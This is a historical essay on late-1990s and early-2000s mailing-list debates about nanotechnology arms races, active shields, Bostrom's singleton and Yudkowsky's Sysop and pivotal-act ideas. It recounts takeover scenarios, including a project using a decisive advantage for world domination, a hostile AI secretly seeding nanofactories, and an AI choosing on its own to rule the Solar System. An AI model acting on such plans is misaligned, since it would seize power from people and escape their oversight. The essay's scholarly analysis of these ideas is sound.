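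In *Goo prophylaxis*, Feynman (1997) made the most detailed case against a runaway winner. He agreed that an army facing mature nanotechnology would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship, but he denied that anyone would develop such technology in one step. Stiffer materials allow more precise assemblers, which can build still stiffer materials. He imagined machines made of something like nylon, as living cells are, building machines of something like Kevlar, and so on through quartz and sapphire to diamond. Each step would take thousands of person-years of work by good scientists and engineers. By the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience in fighting with the earlier kinds.

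Bostrom asked why the steps should be so hard, since Drexler had already produced some nice designs. Feynman compared a replicator with the simplest known bacterium, which needs about a million bits of genetic information. The first software of that size he knew of, IBM's OS/360, took 5,000 man-years. In a later message he added that a nearly good enough replicator is useless, because a machine that on average breaks down before it finishes copying itself will never multiply. He also pointed out that Drexler and Merkle's designs were more or less the first that hadn't exploded in simulation. Bostrom wrote "I stand corrected" about his claim that the designs were optimized.

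Bostrom gave a better reply when he argued that the leader in the race would work as hard as its pursuers and would start ahead of them. Even if development was long and slow, he thought, one small step would at some point bring a huge military advantage, and whoever took it first would win easily. He thought the thread's participants might be discussing these questions more incisively than anyone had before, and that the questions lay "at the very heart of the future".

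Feynman also accepted an exception to his case. Bostrom suggested that if superintelligence came first, it could do a thousand years of research in a short time, so nanotechnology would mature almost at once. "I entirely agree," Feynman answered. His gradual arms race therefore depends on humans doing the engineering.

On August 29, Forste (1997) replied in *Goo prophylaxis* to Bostrom's argument that a replicator need not be optimized to be useful. Forste wrote that defenders could easily design countermeasures to a crude replicator, or simply use a blowtorch. He argued that a serious military threat would take a great many engineers, and that published science would probably keep up with any secret project unless governments spent heavily on secrecy. He considered designer plagues a much nearer danger.

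Bostrom's September 1 reply to Feynman also applies to Forste's objection about blowtorches. Bostrom argued that designers could seal a replicator's delicate parts off from the environment, and that even if it worked only in a tank, its owner could build unlimited military equipment "practically for free". This answers Forste only by changing the threat from runaway goo to an ordinary war with a very productive enemy. Immune systems offer little defense against such an enemy, but nuclear weapons might work, and Bostrom had allowed that they would keep some deterrent value in the early stages.

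Sullivan thought the leader might not stay ahead for long. He wrote that trailing laboratories could pool their work and bring more brainpower to the problem than the leader could. Ordinary public science might pool this work without any special effort. Bostrom answered that the leader could cooperate too, and would be the more attractive partner. Feynman then pointed out that latecomers at least know what works. Bostrom agreed that this put them ahead of where the leader had once been, but said they would still be behind its current position.

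Both men describe real behavior, since weaker states sometimes unite against a strong one and sometimes join it. But the followers can make an attack too risky by getting close to the leader, without fully catching up. Bostrom's answer therefore works only if the leader has made one of the sudden military jumps Bostrom describes and the followers have not.

### Would it gain by winning?

Feynman also doubted that conquest would be profitable. He argued that nanotechnology would make war cheaper, but would also make the spoils cheaper, since anyone who wanted natural resources could get them from the asteroid belt. He accused Bostrom of ignoring that trade could be more profitable than conquest, and appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a much more productive country gains by trading with a less productive one.

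Bostrom replied on August 31 with a cost-benefit analysis. He considered a superintelligence deciding whether to destroy a budding rival that had refused a negotiated merger. It would spend resources on the attack, repair some damage, and give up whatever it might have gained from trade. In return it would get its rival's half of all the resources anyone would ever colonize, and permanent safety from that rival. It could make up for the lost trade by using the captured resources to produce the same goods itself. Bostrom allowed exceptions for a balance of terror in which both sides would perish and for certain kinds of strong ethical motives.

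According to Forrest Bishop's summary of the replies, Finney took Bostrom's side on the economics. Finney wrote that the winner doesn't lose the rival's resources, because it takes them over. He is right about the principle, since comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than successful theft.

Still, the analysis depends on how much the attacker wants the second half of the universe. Count possession of everything as 1, and let *h* be the value of keeping only half. If an attack succeeds with probability *q*, if failure means losing everything, and if *s* is the chance of surviving beside the rival in peace, then attacking is the better bet when

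*q* > *s* × *h*

An attacker that values resources strictly by quantity has *h* = 0.5. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 50 percent, even if peace would be perfectly safe. A government whose citizens would be almost as happy with half the universe might have *h* = 0.99, and should attack a harmless rival only if it were at least 99 percent sure of winning. Fear of a future attack lowers both thresholds. If the second government saw a 30 percent chance that its rival would one day destroy it, it should attack if its chance of winning were at least about 70 percent.

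Bostrom's claim is hard to refute because it covered only a power that was able to eliminate its competitors, which makes *q* close to 1. But that condition leaves out most of the difficulty, because no government could be certain beforehand that it had the ability. Adams accepted the claim for a world with two powers but rejected it for a world with more.

Other critics pointed to losses that Bostrom had left out. Bishop argued that conquest destroys information that nobody can reconstruct, and he compared it to the burning of the library at Alexandria. Sullivan asked what a nanotechnology laboratory would do with the universe after wiping out everyone else, since its staff would not know how to treat Alzheimer's disease or modify an airplane. Bostrom found the argument about information completely unconvincing. Sullivan's version is stronger, at least if the attackers are human, because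 they would need a civilization to live in.

### Forecast and judgment

Grant had said that Bostrom seemed to be on the side of the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets, and that he himself favored the "Armadillos". Forste (1997), in another message titled *Goo prophylaxis*, thought he shared Grant's preference. Bostrom answered on August 27 that he had not sided with anyone and had discussed only what was likely to happen. He thought it important not to let wishes influence such estimates.

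This distinction is sensible, and the later messages help to keep it clear. The claim that a power would gain by eliminating its rivals is about incentives. Bostrom explained that it didn't mean the first power *would* eliminate them, though he thought that rather likely. Saying that one group *should* have the technology is a recommendation, but Bostrom had agreed with exactly that recommendation the day before he said he had taken no side.

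Finney doubted the forecast. On September 2 he wrote that few people would kill innocent people worldwide just because they might one day become competitors. He expected the first laboratories to start on countermeasures almost immediately, and still found Drexler's idea of deploying shields ahead of time more plausible than the extreme schemes on the list. Two days later he also argued against the recommendation. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, and he thought the world was very likely better for it, despite the Cold War. A country that began with such an attack might go on to crush any other country that resisted, and then dissent at home. He admitted that this was "a pretty fuzzy argument", and that a nanotech conqueror, unlike a nuclear one, might leave no resistance behind.

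Bostrom was not sure what would have been best in 1945. He observed that the strike hadn't happened, and thought a future nanotech power might also hold back, even if its restraint was bound to end in catastrophe. The single power he had in mind would be open to everybody willing to cooperate, which he hoped would mean most of the world, perhaps without some rogue states and possibly China. Its members would force those countries to cooperate or give up their military power. They would not exterminate anyone, but would do "whatever it takes" to keep the holdouts from having dangerous nanotechnology. If people wanted more diversity, they could design it in afterward.

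This is much milder than destroying a rival, as in his cost-benefit analysis, and close to Drexler's alliance of democracies. It is also plainly a recommendation. Sullivan asked what had happened to the idea that nanotechnology would dissolve the world's states into nanarchy, and suggested delivering wealth directly to the people of hostile states instead.

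## What did Bostrom's singleton take from the nanotechnology debate?

In August 1997 Bostrom had offered the list his own picture of a world without government, the "Safe Libertarian Future". Its people value freedom above everything else, but as nanotechnology approaches, they realize that if everyone stays free to use it, some mad person will design a doomsday virus. So they all "upload" (move their minds into a computer) and leave a single robot able to act in the physical world. Its hardware lets it obey only instructions that a majority of the uploads have agreed on. Inside the simulation people can do whatever they like except commit mass murder, because the simulated physics doesn't allow destructive nanomachines.

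Bostrom could think of no other way for an almost completely libertarian society, "without any guardian or international government", to last long once strong nanotechnology arrived. When a list member who signed as den Otter asked whether people who refused would have to upload or die, Bostrom answered "Yes." The society might need no guardian once it was running, but somebody would need overwhelming force to set it up. Den Otter thought people could stay both free and safe only by leaving Earth in different directions and travelling until they were about a million light-years apart. Bostrom replied that they would need somewhere to live for the next million years.

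The scheme has most of the features of what Bostrom would soon call a singleton. The uploads have no rival, they decide jointly what happens outside the computer, and otherwise they live as they please. It differs from an active shield, which searches for dangerous machines, because under the scheme nobody can build such machines. Four days after answering den Otter, Bostrom told the list that he was planning a paper on "nanotechnology and strategy" that would draw on its discussions.

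### A word in search of a definition

Bostrom was also working on the broader question of whether very different civilizations would end up alike. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he revised until September 1998, suggested that advanced cultures might converge because their superintelligent machines would all discover the same reasons and persuade every government. He also proposed that the future might contain only a few "tracks", courses of development that a civilization is unlikely to leave once it starts on them. He gave the example of a religion that uses drugs and brain implants to keep its converts, comes to dominate the Earth, and then rebuilds the cosmos to suit its values. Bostrom discusses gray goo and the military use of nanotechnology in the essay, and thanks Drexler, Gubrud and several people from the 1997 thread, but he doesn't use the word "singleton".

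On September 8, 1998, Bostrom defined a singleton for the list as "a power which does not face any external competition" and whose behavior is limited only by physical nature and its own standards. The "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the fairly near future. Yudkowsky had described the idea as a noncompetitive ecology, and Bostrom corrected him, saying that a singleton has no external rivals but could choose to have savage competition within it. He also linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject on his website at hedweb.com.

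This definition doesn't depend on any technology, but a message Bostrom posted the same day suggests how one group might quickly get ahead of everyone else. In *Singularity*, Bostrom (1998) argued that an assembler would make it possible to upload people and build computers fast enough to run them at a million times normal speed. Within a day, the best human minds would each live through more than two thousand years. In that time they could run experiments in a molecular laboratory at molecular speed, design better computers for themselves and build machines to gather raw materials.

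Bostrom didn't say that these uploads would belong to a single group, but the argument supplies the sudden jump he had needed in 1997, when Carl Feynman expected nanotechnology to mature through many slow steps. A laboratory that began a day before its rivals would have completed two thousand years of thinking by the time they started.

In November Bostrom told the list that he was still looking for "a really good definition" of a singleton. He said that a singleton could contain many independent minds. The idea had more to do with "global efficiency", and a singleton would avoid the kind of wasteful race to colonize space that Robin Hanson had described. The hypothesis didn't specify what goal the world would pursue efficiently. One possible goal was to let everybody pursue their own aims without coercion.

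Peter McCluskey, another list member, thought "noncoercive world government" was a good name for this, and that it sounded odd because nobody could satisfy all those desires at once. Bostrom replied that freedom from coercion doesn't mean getting everything one wants. If people were uploads, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from forming their own communities. This repeats the Safe Libertarian Future from fifteen months earlier, and is the clearest evidence that Bostrom carried something from the nanotechnology thread into the new concept.

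Hanson suggested that Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One could then describe the whole system as optimizing something, rather than as a set of agents in conflict. This account includes efficiency but leaves out the single power. Many independent states could reach an efficient outcome through good treaties, and a singleton could be stupid or cruel enough to leave everybody worse off than necessary. Bostrom later dropped efficiency from his definition and went back to defining a singleton by its control.

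### The gap before the shield

Bostrom wrote about shields at greater length in *Existential Risks* (2002), which he presented in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The paper defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a rough ranking of the sudden disasters that could cause extinction, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and accidental gray goo sixth. He thanked Freitas, Gubrud and Treder for their comments, along with Curt Adams from the 1997 thread.

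Bostrom thought that a destructive replicator would be much easier to develop than an effective defense against it, which he called a global nanotech immune system or, using Drexler's term, an "active shield". The world would therefore probably go through a "period of vulnerability", when somebody would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. Drexler had proposed sealed laboratories and limited assemblers for the same period. Bostrom wanted to know how much harder the immune system would be to design than the replicator, and how long governments could regulate nanotechnology strictly. He didn't estimate either, though he thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 25 percent.

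Bostrom repeated Gubrud's warning about arms races and first strikes. States would feel these pressures even if all of them had a working shield against a terrorist's replicators, so a shield would not end the danger.

Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential, so he looked at the order in which technologies arrive. He later generalized this view in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) as the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, research policy can change when a dangerous capability arrives but cannot prevent it permanently.

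"Differential technological development" is Bostrom's name for trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he thought nanotechnological defenses should be in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered work that helped attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless responsible countries did it. Then it was useful because it increased their lead over potential enemies. Drexler had wanted the democracies to keep their lead for much the same reason.

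Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. People would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway, and once it existed it could design a shield quickly and shorten the period of vulnerability. Nanotechnology would do little in return to make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence has a chance *a* of ending in disaster, while nanotechnology has a chance *n* if it comes first and a smaller chance *m* if superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is

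- (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*) if nanotechnology comes first;
- (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence comes first.

If *a* and *n* are both 20 percent and *m* is 5 percent, putting superintelligence first raises the chance of survival from 64 to 76 percent. But the comparison assumes that *a* is the same in both cases. If hurrying to build superintelligence first raised *a* above about 33 percent, the advantage would disappear. Bostrom also wrote an imaginary dialogue, "The World in 2050". Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech* quotes its ending, which calls for greater-than-human intelligence to build defenses against nano-attacks, and for pressing on toward it "with all possible speed", a pace that could raise *a*.

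### Force as a last resort

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described a hypothetical emergency in which force might be justified. A leading laboratory has just built a fairly general assembler. Designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the Internet, a reliable immune system is much harder to build, and other laboratories are only a few steps behind. He thought somebody would eventually release a replicator and destroy the biosphere unless the leading countries kept assemblers from spreading until countermeasures were ready.

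Bostrom hoped that most nations would accept temporary limits on assemblers and thorough monitoring. The others would face pressure to join, then force if persuasion failed. He considered even the decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted the intervention to be no larger than necessary and thought it might be right to compensate the offending country's people.

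In 1997 Bostrom expected a coalition to do "whatever it takes" to keep nanotechnology from holdouts. His later plan is more careful, since it limits the force and is supposed to end when a shield is ready. But if nobody can build a reliable shield, the plan has no obvious end. The countries that judge whether a rival has regulated enough would also benefit from keeping the technology to themselves, and Bostrom proposed no independent judge.

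In the main text of *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recommended an "integrated international security system" against arms races. He didn't mention a singleton there, and he left the system's details for others to work out. The word "singleton" appears in the appendix, where the problem he discusses is evolution.

### Why a singleton might have to last

Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) in May 2001. In one of its scenarios, uploads can copy themselves almost instantly. To compete, some of them hire specialized mental modules to do their arithmetic, talking and finally decisions, until no conscious mind is left. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but give up humor, love and play because these no longer help them compete. Bostrom called agents that keep both consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic".

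Even a small difference in efficiency would be enough for the single-minded uploads to far outnumber the eudaemonic ones. If the two groups start out equal, and the single-minded double every ten days and the eudaemonic every eleven, the single-minded will outnumber the others ten to one after a year and a hundred to one after two, as long as there are computers to run them all.

A society could tax the single-minded and subsidize the eudaemonic, but it would then grow more slowly than societies that didn't. The competition would move from individuals to societies. A singleton has no competitors at the top level, so it could maintain the subsidy indefinitely. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. He considered whether some eudaemonic agents might survive a general war by joining the winning side, if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently and verifiably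 to an alliance. But such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and war would be a destructive way to create one.

Nanotechnology plays almost no part in this argument. Bostrom cites Drexler only for the technical point that encryption can keep a replicator from evolving. This helps him only a little, since new kinds of agent could also arise through learning or by combining modules.

Hanson's work on space gave Bostrom a similar argument. In Hanson's model, colonists who spend everything on sending out more colonists reach new resources first, and selection favors them until they have burned up the "cosmic commons". Hanson defended the model on the Extropians' list in July 1998, quoting an objection from a member called Dan C., who expected a single superintelligence. Dan C. argued that Hanson's race might never happen because selection applies to populations. Hanson wondered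 how one grand entity could avoid replication and mutation in all its parts. Seven weeks later Bostrom posted his definition of a singleton, which allowed for fierce competition inside it. He didn't present the definition as an answer to Hanson, but it is one, because the parts may compete as long as nothing outside competes with the whole.

The claim that *only* a singleton would do is open to doubt. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defense. A good shield would provide the third. If a society can easily hold on to what it has, less pleasant neighbors can outgrow it without taking it over. Bostrom's partial reply was that protecting existing property doesn't protect unclaimed resources, and nearly all of the universe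 is unclaimed. So a shield might save the eudaemonic agents from extinction but leave them with a tiny share of the universe's resources.

Bostrom also cited *Nonzero* (1999), in which the journalist Robert Wright traced the growth of human societies. He followed the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international organizations, and thought its natural end was a singleton. This is his weakest argument, because nations can cooperate more and more without ever creating an authority that can overrule them all. Empires have also broken up, which is the main reason the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today.

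### The definition of 2005

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a note of seven pages that appeared in a journal the following year, brought these lines of thought together. He defined a singleton as a world order that has one "decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include

1. the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
2. the ability to control the major features of its domain effectively, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

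A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or an upload that had made itself superintelligent and taken over the world. A singleton could also form if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, an idea that Bostrom had explored in *Predictions from Philosophy?*. He stressed that the concept is much broader than world government. All singletons have the ability to solve global coordination problems, whether or not they use it well.

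The two powers help to separate a singleton from things that resemble it:

| Arrangement | Can it prevent every threat to its supremacy? | Does it control the major features of its domain? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government with no independent power in reach | Yes, if it can also put down revolts | Yes | Yes |
| World government on Earth, with independent space colonies nearby | No | Only on Earth | No |
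| Hegemon, the strongest of several independent states | No; it can only deter or outmatch its rivals | Partly, through influence | No |
| Active shields under several owners | No | No | No |
| Worldwide shield with one fixed rule | Only the threats its rule covers | No | No |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Yes, if its followers can detect and punish every serious breach | Yes, if it covers enough of life | Sometimes |

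The shield with one rule is the hardest of these to classify. Its machines would destroy every unlicensed replicator in the world, do nothing else, and be under nobody's control. Nations would still set taxes, move borders and fight ordinary wars, so the shield would lack the second power. It would also lack the first unless its rule allowed it to fight off bombs, saboteurs and newer machines that were not replicators.

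Yet Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligent singleton might be "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", almost undetectable in daily life. People living under such a singleton might not be able to tell it from an active shield, even though it could do more and chooses not to. Drexler's definition of an active shield requires built-in constraints, which keep the shield from doing more and becoming a singleton as long as they hold. A person or government able to rewrite those constraints may become a singleton.

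Drexler's alliance of democracies is also a borderline case. Bostrom counted "a stable alliance of leading powers" as a possible singleton, but Drexler's allies would coordinate mainly on who may have unrestricted assemblers. They would need to work together on much more to control the major features of the world.

A moral code needs no central office at all. In Bostrom's example, the code tells people to favor others who follow it. Suppose a fraction *f* of the people one deals with follow the code, each gives a fellow follower an advantage worth *b*, they recognize a follower with probability *r*, and following the code costs *c* per dealing. Joining pays when

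*f* × *r* × *b* > *c*

If the advantage is five times the disadvantage and people recognize followers 80 percent of the time, the code begins to spread by self-interest once a quarter of the population has adopted it. Better monitoring lowers that threshold. Bostrom seems to have taken the idea of a moral code from an unpublished essay by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, which he cited in the evolution paper.

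Under Bostrom's condition, such a code is a singleton only if it is broad enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior" throughout the world. A code that only forbade replicators would fail this condition, as the shield with one rule does. Even a broad code is an odd "decision-making agency", because it has nobody to decide what to do when something new happens. It would need an amendment procedure, and whoever ran that procedure would start to look like a government.

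A looser definition on the EA Forum, a website associated with the effective altruism movement, requires humanity to "behave roughly like a coherent agent". This wording suits the moral code better, but it weakens Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, which is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not. Counting more kinds of order as singletons makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative about who will hold power. Bostrom had also replaced the "non-distant future" of 1998 with "eventually".

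### What the notes credit to nanotechnology

Bostrom listed four kinds of problem that a good singleton could solve: dangerous arms races, a race to colonize space, extreme inequality, and evolution toward a terrible future. He cited Gubrud on arms races with weapons based on nanotechnology. He cited Drexler for the idea that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to keep others from catching up. The 2005 note doesn't mention shields, so Bostrom acknowledged a debt there only to Drexler's idea of a leading force.

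The argument about inequality also begins with a decisive lead. A state, group or person that used such a lead to seize enormous resources might become a singleton. Bostrom thought a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This is a reason to agree on a common authority before anyone knows who will win, although the likely winner has the least reason to agree.

Bostrom warned that a bad singleton would not face the pressures that a bad state does. When a state goes bad, rivals may overtake it, neighbors may intervene, its people may leave, and better-run countries provide a model for reform. A singleton would have no rivals or neighbors, and surveillance and mind control might make a bad one permanent. Adams had given a similar warning in 1997 about relying on one immune system for the whole world. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep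 a variety of societies within it, which would give its people examples to learn from, but nobody outside could rescue them if the top level failed.

Most of this would survive if molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible. Neither the definition nor the appeal to history depends on it. The evolution argument needs minds that can copy themselves, but they could run on ordinary computers. Hanson's race needs spacecraft that can reproduce, but their factories could be large. The decisive lead could come from AI alone. The argument would lose the period of vulnerability before a shield and the most extreme form of Gubrud's arms race, in which a country fills its arsenals in a day. Nanotechnology made a single power seem urgent and physically easy to impose, but the concept is coherent without it.

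### *Superintelligence* and the vulnerable world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a decisive lead central to his argument. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, which a project could use to form a singleton. He thought the outcome would depend heavily on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. One project will probably finish before the next begins if this takes days or weeks, but several will probably advance together if it takes decades. Feynman and Bostrom had disagreed about nanotechnology on the same grounds.

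The book also returns to the question of whether a leader would use its advantage. Bostrom's 1997 cost-benefit analysis had considered this question only for a superintelligence. He now added that human leaders may hold back, because people seldom bet everything they have on a 50% chance of doubling it.

Nanotechnology remains in the book mainly as something a superintelligence might invent. In one scenario, a hostile AI secretly spreads tiny factories across the globe, which then produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. Bostrom kept the idea of differential technological development and still saw reasons to want superintelligence before other dangerous technologies. But he now separated "state risks", which add up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come with a particular transition. Moving faster reduces state risks, but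 having longer to prepare may reduce step risks. This distinction addresses the weakness in the earlier case for speed.

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is closer to the 1997 debate, although it applies to any technology. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. One type of black ball lets small groups cause mass destruction easily, like the private bombs he had warned the Extropians about. Another gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, as Gubrud had feared.

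As remedies for these cases, Bostrom considered preventive policing thorough enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state. To illustrate the policing, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that computers and human officers would monitor. This system would watch people who might build hostile machines, whereas the global immune system would have inspected cells, soil and air for the machines themselves. He acknowledged that the surveillance could help a tyrant, and he didn't recommend building the system immediately.

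Bostrom's more recent work on governing AI puts less weight on a single authority. In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), he proposed that one or more companies develop human-level AI under a government framework, with shares open to investors worldwide. The plan would spread ownership before anyone had won, as the 2005 note recommended, but it leaves open whether one company or several would succeed.

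## How did a protective first move become the pivotal act?

On September 3, 1997, the day Bostrom posted his list of near-agreements, Yudkowsky answered with a list of his own, which included advice for whoever won the race. Yudkowsky (1997), in *NANO*, made three recommendations:

1. Research into nanotechnology should continue.
2. The first group to gain it should immediately disable almost all nuclear weapons, leaving only enough to destroy outbreaks of goo.
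3. Before announcing its success, the group should develop evacuation capsules and a crude immune system. If necessary, it should contact Bill Gates or the US government.

Yudkowsky didn't say why the group should disarm the nuclear powers, but the rest of the message suggests a reason. He thought that five or more governments with nanotechnology would be unstable, and that some governments, such as China's, would launch nuclear attacks if others shut them out. A group that had already disabled their missiles could shut them out more safely. He wanted to keep a few warheads because he thought that immune systems could not stop a large outbreak, and that stopping one would take large-scale defensive nanotechnology armed with nuclear weapons.

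He wanted the restriction on nanotechnology to last only until everyone had an immune system and a capsule for escaping into space.

This plan already has several features of a pivotal act. The first group to reach a decisive technology prepares in secret, disables other people's essential hardware without their consent, and gains time to build a more lasting protection. The plan is also extremely risky, because a government whose missiles began to fail would not know who was responsible and might fire the rest while it still could. The group would have to disarm every nuclear power at almost the same time, with machines it had never used in a real conflict.

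### Replacing the group with an AI

Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to want an AI in charge instead of a group of people. In *SITE*, a New Year's Day message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to use open-source software to start an AI industry and reach the "Singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by about 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* describes the goal as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". It names nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.

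That September, Yudkowsky summed up the change in a message that Leitl (2000) quoted and attacked in *Fwd*. Yudkowsky wrote that transhumanists had turned up in the 1980s with ideas for defending the world from gray goo, and "Singularitarians" in the 1990s with the idea of "bypassing the whole problem via superintelligence". This is the best evidence that the AI guardian descends from the active shield, because the guardian's main advocate presented it as a new answer to the same problem. But "bypassing" is also a fair description, since Yudkowsky proposed building something that could design shields or make them unnecessary, rather than improving their design himself.

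The two ideas came up together in January 2001, when John Marlow objected on the list to the AI in Drexler's shields. He thought it unwise to create something smarter than people and then give it all the weapons. Yudkowsky replied that it seemed wiser than giving them to a human, because "we *know* what humans do with weapons". Yudkowsky also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because a friendly AI could help with nanotechnology, but a successful shield can't build a friendly AI. Bostrom gave much the same reason three months later.

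Two days later Yudkowsky took a more extreme position. He saw no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war, so he put the chance of human survival at

P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to create AI makes it friendly)

If the three probabilities are 50, 80 and 50 percent, humanity has a 20 percent chance. Raising the first to 75 percent raises the total to 30 percent, which seems a strong argument for speed unless haste also lowers the last probability. A drop from 50 to about 33 percent would cancel the gain, and haste could do the same in Bostrom's argument. The formula also depends on his claim that no world that gets nanotechnology first can survive. He argued that offensive weapons had overpowered defenses since the invention of the intercontinental missile, and that nanotechnology would remove everything that had prevented nuclear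 war. Those are reasons to expect danger, but they don't show that war is certain.

Marlow asked why people shouldn't make themselves smarter instead of creating an alien intelligence. Michael Butler, another member, thought people would have to make themselves smarter and also raise any AI properly. Yudkowsky thought people could not avoid AI for long. He wrote that the world's networked computers were already powerful enough to run one, and that nanotechnology would make computers so fast that anyone could create an AI by brute force, without understanding it.

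### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called his guardian the "Sysop", short for system operator, the person who looks after a shared computer. In the January thread he also called it a "Guardian AI", and wrote that its builders should create the mind they would be willing to become if that were the only way to get a Sysop, rather than think of controlling it.

Yudkowsky had defended the idea since at least March 2000, in a dispute with den Otter and others who preferred to become superintelligent themselves and take their chances. He argued that if a thousand such people fought it out, each would have a 0.1 percent chance of winning. A trusted Sysop might have only a 30 percent chance of working, but he considered that far better. By the same reasoning, such a Sysop is the better bet whenever there are at least four equal contenders.

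The comparison assumes that the contenders must fight until one is left. When a list member suggested mutually assured destruction as an alternative, Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't work for nanotechnology, and certainly not for superintelligent minds. In 1997 he had thought that three or four owners of nanotechnology might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, depending on the odds of a successful first strike, but he now ruled this out without giving those odds.

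The fullest account is in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan for a benevolent AI that his Singularity Institute published in June 2001. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defines the Sysop as a superintelligence that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System, and calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever people asked unless they broke a few basic rules, for example by killing someone, taking more than their share of resources, or uploading someone by force. In the scenario he sketched,

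- a friendly AI develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route;
- it builds a Sysop or turns itself into one;
- the Sysop sweeps the Earth with nanomachines or whatever smaller machines physics allows;
- everyone may then upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or take time to decide.

People could choose where to live, but they could not opt out of having a Sysop. It would be present even on Earth, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", so that nobody could start a war or torture a conscious program on a home computer.

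Yudkowsky argued for a single operating system by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded humanity lives peacefully in many independent communities called polises. He objected that Egan doesn't explain why they all stay at peace, and asked what would happen if each new AI ruled its own polis. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and consume everybody who wasn't behind impregnable defenses. "Flip through a deck of cards long enough," he wrote, and you will turn up the ace of spades. If each new AI has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, there is a 37 percent chance that the first hundred include no aggressors, and a 5 percent chance that the first three hundred include none. Bostrom's calculation about private bombs is the same, with people in place of AIs. It assumes that the existing good AIs can't combine to stop the bad one.

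If every polis in Egan's world had a perfect defense, the ruler of an evil polis could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could break in to save them. In 1997 the participants had worried about whether shields could work. Yudkowsky now thought an unbreakable shield would be worse than one that failed, because it would protect tyrants as well as their neighbors.

He thought a Friendly AI would have to decide for itself whether to become the Sysop, rather than do so on its programmers' orders. If it discovered that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, it would favor many independent civilizations. The Sysop was therefore a forecast of what a wise AI would do, and it left a momentous political decision to the AI.

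Bostrom's Safe Libertarian Future had at least let a majority of the uploads control the one robot in the physical world. In September 2000, Alex Bokov proposed something similar on the list, a nanotechnology control system that would carry out the consensus of humanity as expressed through markets and reputations. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had advised that the first group should disable the world's missiles. Now he thought the equivalent power in Bokov's system was too much for any group of humans, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group". He also expected any system simple enough for people to design to be easy to break.

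### Despots and nannies

Leitl had demanded proof that an AI that kept rewriting itself would stay within its original limits. He also asked how the Sysop would guard against hostile replicators, including any that arose in its own machinery. Yudkowsky answered, "Solar Defense is the Sysop's problem." He had thus given the shield's former role to the AI, along with all the engineering questions that Freitas was trying to answer that same year.

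Anders Sandberg, who had argued for several shields in 1997, compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. He wrote in August 2001 that a good despot needs accurate information about everyone's wishes, and that a machine that could process it all would have to be nearly as complex as the society it ruled. Whenever the society grew more complex, the Sysop would have to grow too or hold the society back. He also thought that some threats might be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous. The Sysop would have to permit them or forbid everything that resembled them. If it met a threat it couldn't handle, it might already have stopped people from scattering widely enough for some to survive.

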